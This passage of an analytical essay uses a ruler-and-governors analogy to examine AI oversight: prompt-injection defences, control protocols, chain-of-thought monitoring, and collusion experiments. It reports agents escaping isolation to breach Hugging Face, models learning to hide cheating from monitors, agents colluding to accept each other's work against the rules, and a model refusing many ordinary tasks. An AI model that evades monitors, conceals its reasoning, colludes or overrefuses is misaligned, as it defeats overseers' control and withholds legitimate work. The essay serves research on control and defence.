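They also tested an extended version, multi-CaMeL, because protecting each agent separately still let one agent include outside text in its instructions to another, whose planner would then treat that text as trusted. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool.

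| **Share of attacks that succeeded** | **No CaMeL** | **CaMeL in each agent** | **Multi-CaMeL** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5** | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, every successful attack used the gap between agents. The ruler would have the same problem if she never read the governors' letters but the captain of her guard did and passed on their requests as his own advice.

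GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, but the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which people could adapt their attacks and found weaknesses in every leading model tested. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when they contained no attack, and this caution may also have lowered the rate at which attacks succeeded against it.

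### Tasks that need a second look

CaMeL also lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Most of the failures happened because the planner had to write its program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can search for something, look at the result and decide what to do next. CaMeL's planner can include alternatives in its program, such as a different search if the first one fails, but only for problems it foresees. If a result shows that the task needs an extra step, the program cannot add it.

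In some failed tasks, a specialised agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates in the request, so it returned data for a different machine or period, and the program carried on with that. The planner might have noticed the mistake, but it had set all the steps in advance and never saw what the agent returned.

The researchers also had to give the planner the format of each tool's output in advance, because it couldn't inspect the output. They consider this a small task, needed only once for each set of tools. It would be harder for a ruler, because her governors may need to report something that her forms have no space for.

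If 1% of an agent's tasks contain planted instructions, isolating the planner prevents a successful attack in about 0.13% of all tasks on average (0.01 × 12.7%) and makes 21.6% of all tasks fail. By this rough estimate, isolation is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than about 170 failed tasks. For the two strongest models, the threshold rises to almost 1,800 failed tasks because they resist nearly all of these attacks without isolation.

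That may be reasonable for an agent that can empty a bank account, but not for one that books restaurants. The estimate takes the attacks from one benchmark and the failures from another. The protection would be more valuable against attackers who adapted to the model.

### What stricter rules cost

Enforcing the rules about where data may go makes the losses larger. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that it halves CaMeL's usefulness on a set of banking tasks.

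*SPA* (2026) describes another system that plans before it reads. Without the system's data rules, four of 949 attacks succeeded. The rules stopped all four, but they cut the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 53% to 29%. They typically blocked a task because it used outside data in a sensitive action, which many legitimate tasks have to do. For example, an agent can't pay a bill without using an amount that somebody else wrote.

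A system can ask a person to approve such actions instead of blocking them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that data tracking reduces these requests, because the system can tell which actions are safe without asking. An agent without this kind of protection needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals as agents with it to complete the same share of tasks. Fewer requests may also make each approval more meaningful. Willison warns that people who face constant requests may start approving everything, which would leave their authority mostly formal.

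Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) propose a different arrangement in *Language-Based Agent Control*. An agent may read outside text, but its permissions then fall to the level of whoever wrote that text. They tested the worst case by making the part of the agent that read planted instructions obey them. Without the permission rules, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the rules, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the models completed only 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks, compared with 494 to 558 without the rules.

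Their system completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL in the messaging program Slack when both had their rules on, and about 15% more with the rules off. They were testing their own design against a rival, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison. But *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also describes a system without a separate planner and reports usefulness comparable to CaMeL's. Keeping the planner from reading anything may therefore be stricter than necessary, if software can reliably limit what an agent does after it has read something.

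Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks data. They argue that a guarantee that depends on this tracking covers only the data that is tracked. Their own system has machine-checked proofs and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks.

### Dividing one agent's powers among four parts

CaMeL protects an agent from text that other people have written. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, starts from the assumption that the agent itself may be hostile, or that an attacker already controls it. Jing's design gives no single part the power to propose, approve and carry out an action:

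- The planner, which is the AI agent, proposes actions.
- The policy gate applies fixed rules to allow an action, refuse it or ask a person.
- The executor carries out only what the gate has approved.
- The auditor reviews a log of everything the other parts did.

The gate, its rules and the log are all outside the area the agent can change. Jing tested several versions of the design against 117 attempts to get around the rules.

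| **Protection** | **Attempts that succeeded** |
|---|---|
| **None** | 98.3% |
| **A gate that checks the text of commands** | 43.6% |
| **All four parts** | 30.8% |
| **All four parts and a sandbox** | 7.7% |

The sandbox is an operating system feature that limits which files the agent can change, whatever command it uses. The gate has to detect dangerous commands, which an agent can word in many ways. The sandbox acts at a lower level than the gate, where the wording matters less, so it is somewhat like a monitor beneath the operating system.

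The full design refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The sandbox caused all six refusals, because it blocked some places where the gate allowed the agent to work.

The tests also revealed mistakes that Jing had missed when reviewing the design. In an early version, the gate approved a description of an action, and the agent could then change the underlying file before the executor ran it. Jing made the executor check that the file had not changed since approval, which raised the system's block rate for such tampering from 61% to 90%.

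The auditor's log was unreliable too. When two programs wrote to it at once, it lost almost 10% of the records, and with eight it lost 31%. Jing fixed this by making the programs write one at a time. Until then, an auditor could have read the whole log and found nothing wrong, because the missing records left no trace.

Jing also tried simply telling three language models to require approval for anything dangerous. They let through 78% of the dangerous operations. That figure overstates how badly they judged, because Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming an unattended agent would approve its own request. The results in the table use the same assumption, so a careful human approver might lower them.

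The 7.7% also comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing ran 94 attempts against the real sandbox, but only 66 gave a usable test. Of those, 5 succeeded, which is almost the same rate. But they were not the 5 predicted in the simulation, so the agreement may be luck. Jing is an independent researcher who ran all the tests on a single computer, and no other team has repeated them yet.

### Hijacked planners and disloyal agents

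CaMeL doesn't protect against a disloyal planner, because it assumes that the planner will try to carry out the user's request and that the danger comes from text written by strangers. A planner with its own aims could write them into the program without any planted instruction. CaMeL's rules on data and tools might block some of its actions, but keeping it from reading email wouldn't help. This kind of isolation protects a loyal controller from deceptive text, but not from subordinates with the power to overthrow it.

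CaMeL's reader is also a poor model for a governor, because it can do its job without tools. It needs none to find an address in an email, and without them it can safely read anything. A governor needs his soldiers, so the ruler can't make him harmless in the same way. Security engineers can avoid the guardianship dilemma only where they can separate the work that requires contact with outsiders from the work that requires power.

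Jing's design is closer to the problem of usurpation because it treats the agent as an opponent. But Jing assumes that the agent can't alter the gate or its rules, and leaves out collusion between agents. Separating duties works only if the parts don't help one another, and according to an industry analysis Jing cites, AI agents may get round it by approving one another's requests. The tests also used a fixed list of attempts. An agent seeking power could learn from each refusal and wait for a better opportunity, or try to persuade whoever approves its requests.

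Even the narrower problem of hijacking remains difficult for agents with broad jobs. Willison quotes researchers who catalogued six protective designs, including CaMeL's. In 2025 they thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences relied on current language models, so they looked for more limited agents that could still do useful work. A user who wants to send Bob a reminder can describe the whole task in advance, but a ruler often appoints a governor because she can't know what the province will need.

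## Does the argument hold for AI agents more capable than their overseers?

In the historical cases, a minister or general could be cleverer than his ruler only within the range of human ability. AI agents may exceed their overseers by more than that. Agents much more capable than their overseer can persuade it more easily, which strengthens the case for keeping it apart from them. But the case for contact is also stronger, because the overseer can't work out for itself what the agents are doing.

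### Do smarter agents serve their principals worse?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which people gradually lose control of AI systems. Companies and governments use AI to pursue goals they can measure, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, and these measures slowly stop matching what people want. Investors who hope to do good end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have done good. AI systems that seek influence also gain more of it, until people could no longer recover if many systems failed at once.

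The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this doesn't fit what economists know about agents. An agent whom the principal can't fully observe may earn an "agency rent", pay beyond what it would take to hire him. Hanson thinks it plausible that these rents, and the losses from imperfect service, grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If the governors of the three provinces became twice as productive, the ruler's losses to them and her gains would both roughly double, so she would be better off.

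Economists have found many things that make agents harder to control, including hidden information, noisy results and easy coordination among agents, but according to Hanson, intelligence is not among them. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents those agents earn are usually modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse on average by choosing cleverer advisers.

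Christiano objected that economists would normally represent a cleverer agent as one with more information. Hanson answered that only some kinds of information cause trouble, such as what an agent knows about his own effort, and that clever agents needn't have more of those kinds.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong adds that many adult rulers have lost their thrones to their advisers, and the Mamluk takeover in Egypt is a similar case. He argues that economists study agents in places where strong institutions punish serious betrayal, so most of their findings don't apply to agents whom nobody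 can punish.

One commenter objected that a list of deposed children is a biased sample. To learn whether a wider gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, we would need to know whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adults do. Neither Hanson nor Armstrong offered that comparison. Even with it, it would be hard to separate the effect of inexperience from that of weakness, because a child usually has fewer allies than an adult.

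Most economic models, like Tirole's model of the factory, assume that courts will enforce whatever contract the principal and agent agree on. They also include only what the principal loses while the agent does the job, so they leave out the damage done if a governor spends his agency rent on soldiers and marches on the capital.

Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose the ruler pays the northern governor for each bandit who disappears from his province, and the governor pays the bandits to move east. She could have forbidden this if she had thought of it. We can't use a model that assumes she thought of every such action to estimate how often a cleverer agent will find one she missed. Models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent are rare, and a search that included asking specialists in contract theory found only two.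 Hanson says that the models of this kind he knows don't produce huge rents, but there are too few to settle the question.

A calculation illustrates what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the governors produce 100 gold a year and keep 10, leaving the ruler with 90. Each year there is a 1% chance that they overthrow her, and she considers being overthrown as bad as losing 1,000 gold. The governors are worth 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about 79 gold a year, to her. Governors twice as capable would leave her with 180 gold if they stayed loyal. She should prefer them unless their yearly chance of overthrowing her is above about 8.5%. We can learn a lot from economic research about how much governors keep, but very little about the chance that they revolt.

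If people couldn't enforce their agreements with AI agents, they might stop using the agents. That would protect them only if they noticed the problem in time and could do without the agents. Christiano pointed out that a child king is worse off if the king next door gets much cleverer advisers, because the child must then defer more to his own advisers to keep up. The ruler of the three provinces has a hostile neighbour too, so she may not be free to choose less capable governors.

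Economic theory can still help with ordinary problems such as shirking and flattery. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies both economic theory and the common law of agency to AI agents. Both are most useful while a court can hold somebody responsible, such as the company that runs the agent.

### Arguing with a better persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than people who are unusually good at persuasion, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the statement, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their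 partner was an AI or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

AI was more persuasive than every group of people:

| **Human persuaders** | **Shift they caused, in points** | **AI's lead over them, in points** |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary members of the public** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Top tenth of a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
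| **Elite competitive debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for this charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

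AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when it had to write as they did, taking about a minute and a half to write a message of about 55 words. It normally wrote 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell which partners were making false claims.

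A narrow channel should therefore give an overseer some protection. But the restricted AI still shifted opinions by almost 10 points, about 70% of its usual effect. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Overseers could be harder to persuade than these participants because they know they are dealing with an agent, can check its claims and may have to answer for the decision. The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' was no longer detectable. But fading does little to protect an overseer that must decide straight away, because an agent may need it to stay persuaded for only a few minutes. Agents can also return every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

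### An overseer who reads only a few words

Christiano had earlier proposed a much narrower channel as part of a method for training AI. In that method, an overseer splits a hard task among AI assistants and combines their answers. A new AI system learns to do what the whole team did, and copies of it become the assistants for harder tasks. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes two ways to imagine the overseer, but warns that he may have misunderstood some of Christiano's views.

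A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the material as possible. Something in the material, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument, could turn the overseer against their task. A corrupted copy could then pass the same message to others. If 1,000 copies each had a one-in-1,000 chance of being corrupted by what they read, the chance that at least one was corrupted would be about 63%.

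A low-bandwidth overseer reads only messages from a limited set. It can pass other material to its copies without looking at it, much as Willison's planner can display a summary it has never read. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ messages are enough to cover every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ are enough to cover every seven-word phrase.

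A small set of possible messages is safer because engineers can check how the overseer would respond to each one. At one message per second, checking 10⁸ messages would take about three years, and checking 10³⁰ would take far longer than the universe has existed. Even the restricted AI in Hackenburg's experiment had a very large set to choose from, since its messages were about 55 words long. But its aim was to change opinions about policy, while Christiano was worried about messages that would make an overseer sabotage the system.

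The drawback is that the overseer understands much less. Suppose the ruler gives the governors' letters to many clerks, each of whom may read only two words. One clerk reads "more horses", another reads "grain stored" and a third reads "leave cancelled". None of these phrases is alarming by itself, but someone who read all the letters might suspect a march on the capital. The clerks could detect the plan only if the ruler had already written a rule for combining what they read.

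People often understand a whole task without being able to explain how they do it, and Saunders points out that a low-bandwidth overseer can't use that kind of knowledge. For example, it would translate a sentence badly if it saw only a few words at a time. For recognising pictures, Christiano suggested a game in which two debaters break their claims into smaller and smaller ones until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He thought an honest debater could win quite easily, but the game is very different from how a person recognises a cat.

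Saunders also points out that engineers could replace such an overseer with a table listing its answer to every message, much as Graham thought a computer could replace Han Fei's ruler. Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's method when he understood that it relied on this kind of overseer, but he still hoped further research would solve some of the problems.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

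Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, can check this text for signs of trouble. It would be as if the ruler could secretly read her governors' diaries. If the northern governor bought 300 horses, she couldn't tell from the purchase whether he wanted them for patrols or a revolt, but she might find out from his diary.

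OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also argues that a monitor can more reliably catch a model that writes down its intention to cheat than one that doesn't. OpenAI considers such monitoring effective during training and after release, but thinks models could come to reveal less in their reasoning.

A monitor may also need to see more than one step at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that examines each session as a whole. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor.

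This is evidence against giving an overseer only fragments, but it isn't strong. The company had already seen those situations when it built the safeguards, and it decided for itself which missed actions were minor.

Human overseers can't read everything their agents write. At the speed of the AI in the persuasion experiments, an agent could write more than 500,000 words in half an hour, which would take a person about 35 hours to read at 250 words a minute. AI monitors must therefore decide what to pass on, which makes them gatekeepers like the ruler's secretary.

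NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI divides this work. Simple detectors first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the model's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can examine the full record of anything suspicious before a person gets involved. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the detectors don't flag, much as the engineers in Gujarat re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. Activity from the company's most advanced training runs goes straight to the reviewer.

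A random check finds mistakes in the first layer only if the reviewer doesn't make the same ones. As with the three regents, adding monitors helps much less if they fail together. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

### The delay in the Hugging Face incident

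The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were OpenAI models taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels.

| **Date** | **Event** | **Days since the first alert** |
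|---|---|---|
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity | 0 |
| **11 July** | The break-in at Hugging Face was under way | 14 |
| **16 July** | The public learned that AI agents were responsible, but not whose | 19 |
| **21 July** | The public learned that the agents were OpenAI's | 24 |

The last date is the date of the public announcement, so OpenAI may have found out slightly earlier. Even so, OpenAI took over a week to connect the break-in to its own agents.

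The June alert suggests that a lack of information was only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In terms of the three steps an overseer must complete, one of OpenAI's tools had detected something, but nobody acted on it in time.

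OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps before the incident. It focused on the internal uses and training runs that OpenAI considered most dangerous, and it did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

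OpenAI replayed the recorded incident with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, which should have been enough time to stop them. But OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran this test, and an alert in a replay doesn't show that staff would have acted on a real one.

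A later incident is better evidence because it happened while the new system was running. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the network's settings. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The response took minutes instead of weeks, though this is only one case and the account comes from OpenAI.

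How much delay an overseer can tolerate depends on how fast its agents act. A governor's soldiers might need a week to reach the capital, so the ruler could survive an 18-minute delay. An AI agent that needed ten minutes to do serious damage would finish before that delay was over. This is a reason to limit what agents can reach even when monitors are watching them. After the incident, OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test environments or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

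### Why graders shouldn't read the reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning helps an overseer only as long as the model has no incentive to change what it writes. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, could create that incentive. A grader, often another AI model, scores each of the model's attempts at a task, and training then makes the model more likely to behave as it did in the high-scoring ones.

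Suppose a model cheats in 20 of every 100 attempts, and its reasoning mentions the cheating in 16 of them. A grader that reads the reasoning gives those 16 attempts low scores. The model can improve its scores by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. Suppose it stops cheating in eight of those cases and stops mentioning it in the other eight:

| | **Before training** | **After training** |
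|---|---|---|
| **Attempts in which the model cheats** | 20 | 12 |
| **Cheating that its reasoning mentions** | 16 | 0 |
| **Cheating that its reasoning doesn't mention** | 4 | 12 |

The model cheats less than before, but a monitor that relies on its reasoning would wrongly report that the cheating had stopped. Han Fei's ministers had to know what the ruler wanted before they could fake it, whereas a model can learn to fake what a grader wants without any knowledge of the grader, because training rewards the attempts that the grader scores highly.

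OpenAI's answer is to let monitors read the model's reasoning but hide it from the graders that decide the model's scores. The monitors can still raise an alarm, but the model isn't directly rewarded for writing thoughts that look innocent. The ruler could likewise read a governor's diary for signs of revolt but base the governor's pay only on the tax he delivers.

Graders saw the models' reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI looked for signs that this had made the reasoning less useful to monitors and argued that it had not. The reviewer, who discussed the matter with OpenAI staff, mostly agreed with this analysis.

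Some pressure to hide plans may remain even if no grader ever sees the reasoning. Suppose monitors find that a model plans to cheat, and engineers retrain it in different ways until they get a version whose reasoning looks harmless. They may have chosen an honest model or one that cheats without mentioning it. Similarly, if the ruler dismisses a governor for something he wrote only in his diary, the other governors may guess how she found out and stop writing down their plans.

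## Can an overseer be kept apart and still be well informed?

An isolated overseer is harder to capture but less likely to stop a revolt. A simple formula combines the two dangers:

risk of usurpation = p + (1 − p) × a × (1 − d)

Here p is the chance that agents capture the overseer, which the formula treats as a complete loss of control. If they don't capture her, a is the chance that they try to seize control, and d is the chance that she stops them.

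Suppose the ruler of the three provinces can live among her governors, shut herself in her palace, or watch them from a tower where they can't reach her. All the numbers are invented.

| | **p** | **d** | **Risk if a is 10%** | **Risk if a is 20%** | **Risk if a is 50%** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contact** | 10% | 90% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 14.5% |
| **Isolation** | 2% | 50% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 26.5% |
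| **One-way observation** | 3% | 80% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 12.7% |

Isolation is safer than contact if a is below 20% and more dangerous if a is above 20%. One-way observation has the lowest risk in all three columns, but only because she can see so much from the tower. If what she saw let her stop only 60% of attempts, her risk at a = 20% would be 10.8%, hardly lower than with isolation or contact.

The formula also shows how much extra danger of capture a ruler should accept for a new source of information. Suppose a is 20% and the source would raise the isolated ruler's d from 50% to 60%. She should accept it as long as it doesn't raise p above about 4.1%.

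Nobody has measured p, a or d for AI agents in real use. The persuasion experiments are relevant to p, but they measured opinions and donations, not whether an overseer would give up control. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident is relevant to d, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay. Of the three, a is the hardest to measure, because an agent that wants control may wait for years until it expects to succeed.

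For the same reason, a probably depends on d. In the earlier example, a governor with a post to lose marched only if his chance of success was above 36%. He would march on the isolated ruler, who stops half of all attempts, but not on the ruler in the tower, who stops 80%. Better information can therefore prevent attempts as well as defeat them.

### Letters that bypass the secretary

A ruler can raise d by letting several people report by separate routes, so that no gatekeeper can block them all. Emperors of China's Qing dynasty did this with palace memorials, secret reports that officials sent straight to them.

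Ordinary reports passed through offices that copied and summarised them, which spared the emperor tedious detail but could also hide things from him. Academia Sinica's *Palace Memorial* describes how the secret reports, which began under the Kangxi emperor (died 1722), bypassed those offices. An official wrapped his report in yellow silk and had a trusted family servant take it to the capital. The emperor wrote his reply on the report itself in red ink and, as Harvard's *Palace Memorial XF 10.9.17* (2021) explains, returned it to the sender, so he didn't need a secretary to summarise the question or draft the answer.

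Secrecy encouraged officials to write things they would not have said openly. According to The World of Chinese's *Court Confidential*, Kangxi asked certain officials to report on the misconduct of his chosen heir. Because they no longer feared that others would report them for informing on the prince, they sent so many damaging accounts that Kangxi disowned him.

A warning is more likely to reach the ruler when more people can write. If five officials know about a plot and each independently has a 30% chance of writing to the ruler, the chance that at least one warning arrives is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. As with the three regents, extra writers don't help if they all fail together, so the chance falls back to 30% if all five follow the same patron.

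Secret reports also make false accusations easier, because the accused doesn't know about them and so can't respond. An official who wanted a different heir could have exaggerated the prince's faults. The ruler can compare several reports, but this helps only if the writers haven't agreed on a story.

Officials in Qing China increasingly used palace memorials for minor questions, which produced more memorials than the emperor could read. Somebody had to choose which ones he saw, and this work went to the Grand Council, a small group of ministers close to him. Its members and clerks began to read the memorials, summarise them and propose replies, so reports that had bypassed one set of gatekeepers now passed through another. Harvard's *Entry in the Grand Council Record Book (Suishou dengji 隨手登記), DG 21.12.23* describes the register that the council was keeping by the early 1840s, which recorded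 the memorials it received and the edicts its members drafted in response.

The emperor kept some use of the channel. In 1860, British and French troops occupied Beijing, and the Xianfeng emperor fled to his summer capital. His brother, who was negotiating with the British and French, reported that the British had drafted an edict for the emperor to issue. The emperor replied in his own hand, asking whether the British wanted it only for the exchange of treaties or for circulation to the provinces. A distant ruler can ask such questions through a two-way channel, but not from a tower.

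Direct letters also do little against an official whom the ruler trusts. The memorials became firmly established under the Qianlong emperor, according to the National Palace Museum in Taipei. Yet Aihara, Toyooka and colleagues write in *Translation and Notes for Imperial Edicts* that Qianlong's favourite, Heshen, held great power until the emperor died in 1799 and the next emperor removed him. Either officials didn't warn Qianlong about Heshen or Qianlong didn't act on their warnings.

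### Why a direct route can lead to weaker deputies

Friebel and Raith (2004) argue in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* that managers may deliberately recruit weak subordinates if a strong one could communicate directly with top management and take their job. Requiring subordinates to go through their manager can prevent this, but top management then learns less.

Suppose the eastern governor is incapable and has to choose a deputy. With a capable deputy, the province delivers its full tax 60% of the time, and with an incapable one only 30%. The ruler dismisses the governor if the province fails to deliver the full tax, or if a capable deputy proves to her that he would do the job better.

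| **Chance that the deputy's proof reaches the ruler** | **Governor keeps his post with a capable deputy** | **Governor keeps his post with an incapable deputy** |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 60% | 30% |
| **50%** | 30% | 30% |
| **70%** | 18% | 30% |
| **100%** | 0% | 30% |

If either deputy would take the governor the same effort to find, he chooses the incapable one whenever the proof has more than a 50% chance of arriving. The ruler has opened a route for complaints, but the people who could have used it no longer work for her. An incapable deputy may also be slower to notice a plot, so the route she opened to raise d could lower it instead.

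In Friebel and Raith's model, the best policy may be to keep the route closed, open it partly or open it fully. Opening it fully can be best if top management has some control over whom managers hire, if future performance matters more than present performance, or if open communication has some other benefit. News of plots could be such a benefit for a ruler who fears revolt.

The ruler can also reduce the governor's fear. One remedy in the model is to compensate a manager who delivered good results but lost his job to a subordinate. If the payment covers his whole loss, he has no reason to avoid good deputies. Compensation might also make a dismissed governor less likely to revolt, a danger the model leaves out. Or the ruler could take secret letters only from people who can't become governor, such as a tax collector legally barred from the post.

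The evidence for this theory is mostly indirect. Friebel and Raith cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% had subordinates appraise their managers, and management writers who warn that managers resent people going over their heads. But firms may avoid such appraisals for other reasons, such as the time they take. The model also assumes that a subordinate can hide evidence but not forge it, whereas secret letters to an emperor could contain forged evidence.

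### Checks without warning

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers how measures against cartels and bid-rigging could work on AI agents. It defines collusion as undesired cooperation. Collusion in this sense is broader than usurpation, but agents that plan to seize control together must collude.

One of their proposals is to audit agents at random as well as when something looks suspicious. If agents can predict the audits, they can behave well only during them. Random audits also let the overseer learn something about the agents without giving them a chance to plead with her.

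Suppose a governor is smuggling weapons into the capital in 20 carts, and the ruler's guards search a random 5% of all carts. The chance that they search at least one of his is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If he can fit all the weapons into one cart, the chance falls to 5%. Random checks are therefore more likely to catch wrongdoing that takes many steps than a seizure of power that takes only one. They also fail if somebody tells the governor when the guards will search, or if the guards don't recognise the weapons.

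Unlike the ruler, an overseer of AI agents can replay an episode under different conditions. Idowu and colleagues suggest checking whether agents still coordinate when the auditor interrupts their communication. If they stop coordinating, the messages were probably helping. But agents that can see their own records, or go through many audits, may work out what the auditors look for.

### Observers who stay silent

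Idowu and colleagues also propose "shadow agents", AI systems that watch the other agents' messages and actions without taking part. A shadow agent is rewarded only for detecting collusion and doesn't compete with the other agents for anything else. The observation is one-way, with the shadow agent watching instead of the ruler.

Even an observer who sees everything may not know what it means. Two governors who raise the price of grain on the same day may have secretly agreed to do so, or both may have had a bad harvest. AI agents with similar designs and training data may also act alike without agreeing to.

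Suppose a shadow agent watches 1,000 pairs of agents, of which 10 are colluding. It flags 9 of those 10 pairs, but also 5% of the innocent ones, which is about 50 pairs. Only about 15% of its flags are correct. If people have to investigate all 59, they may start dismissing them, which would lower the overseer's d even though the shadow agent missed only one colluding pair.

Idowu and colleagues point out that imperfect flags can still deter collusion by making detection seem more likely. This deterrence works only on agents that know they may be watched, and that knowledge gives them a reason to hide messages in ordinary text or in the timing of their actions.

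### Replacing agents who collude

Rotation breaks up alliances before they become useful, and Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating AI agents and the systems that monitor them. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens after two agents have started to collude.

In each episode, two AI agents checked separate pieces of code and then decided whether to accept each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after receiving the complete record of what the other had done. These records ran to at least 2,000 characters, but each message could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. The agents earned points for judging each other's work correctly, which usually meant accepting it. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both accepted.

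After each pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it in several ways:

| | **GPT-6-Luna** | **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pair learns that the reward has stopped: episodes with collusion** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **One agent replaced, no reward: work the old agent accepts** | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| **One agent replaced, no reward: work the new agent accepts** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
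| **One agent replaced, reward continues: runs in which collusion returns** | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| **Both agents' memories wiped, no reward: episodes with collusion** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent stopped the collusion only when collusion was no longer rewarded. With two of the three models, the old agent and its new partner began colluding sooner than two new agents did. With the third model, two new agents colluded so quickly that an old agent could hardly have made it happen sooner.

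So rotation can fail if the ruler replaces her governors one at a time without removing their reasons for colluding. Replacing them all at once would end the old habits, but the new governors would have the same reasons to collude. When Cahyono kept the reward in place, two new agents colluded at least twice within five episodes in all 15 runs with DeepSeek, 4 of 15 with Gemini and 2 of 15 with GPT-6-Luna. And if the ruler only moves her governors to other provinces, they keep their memories.

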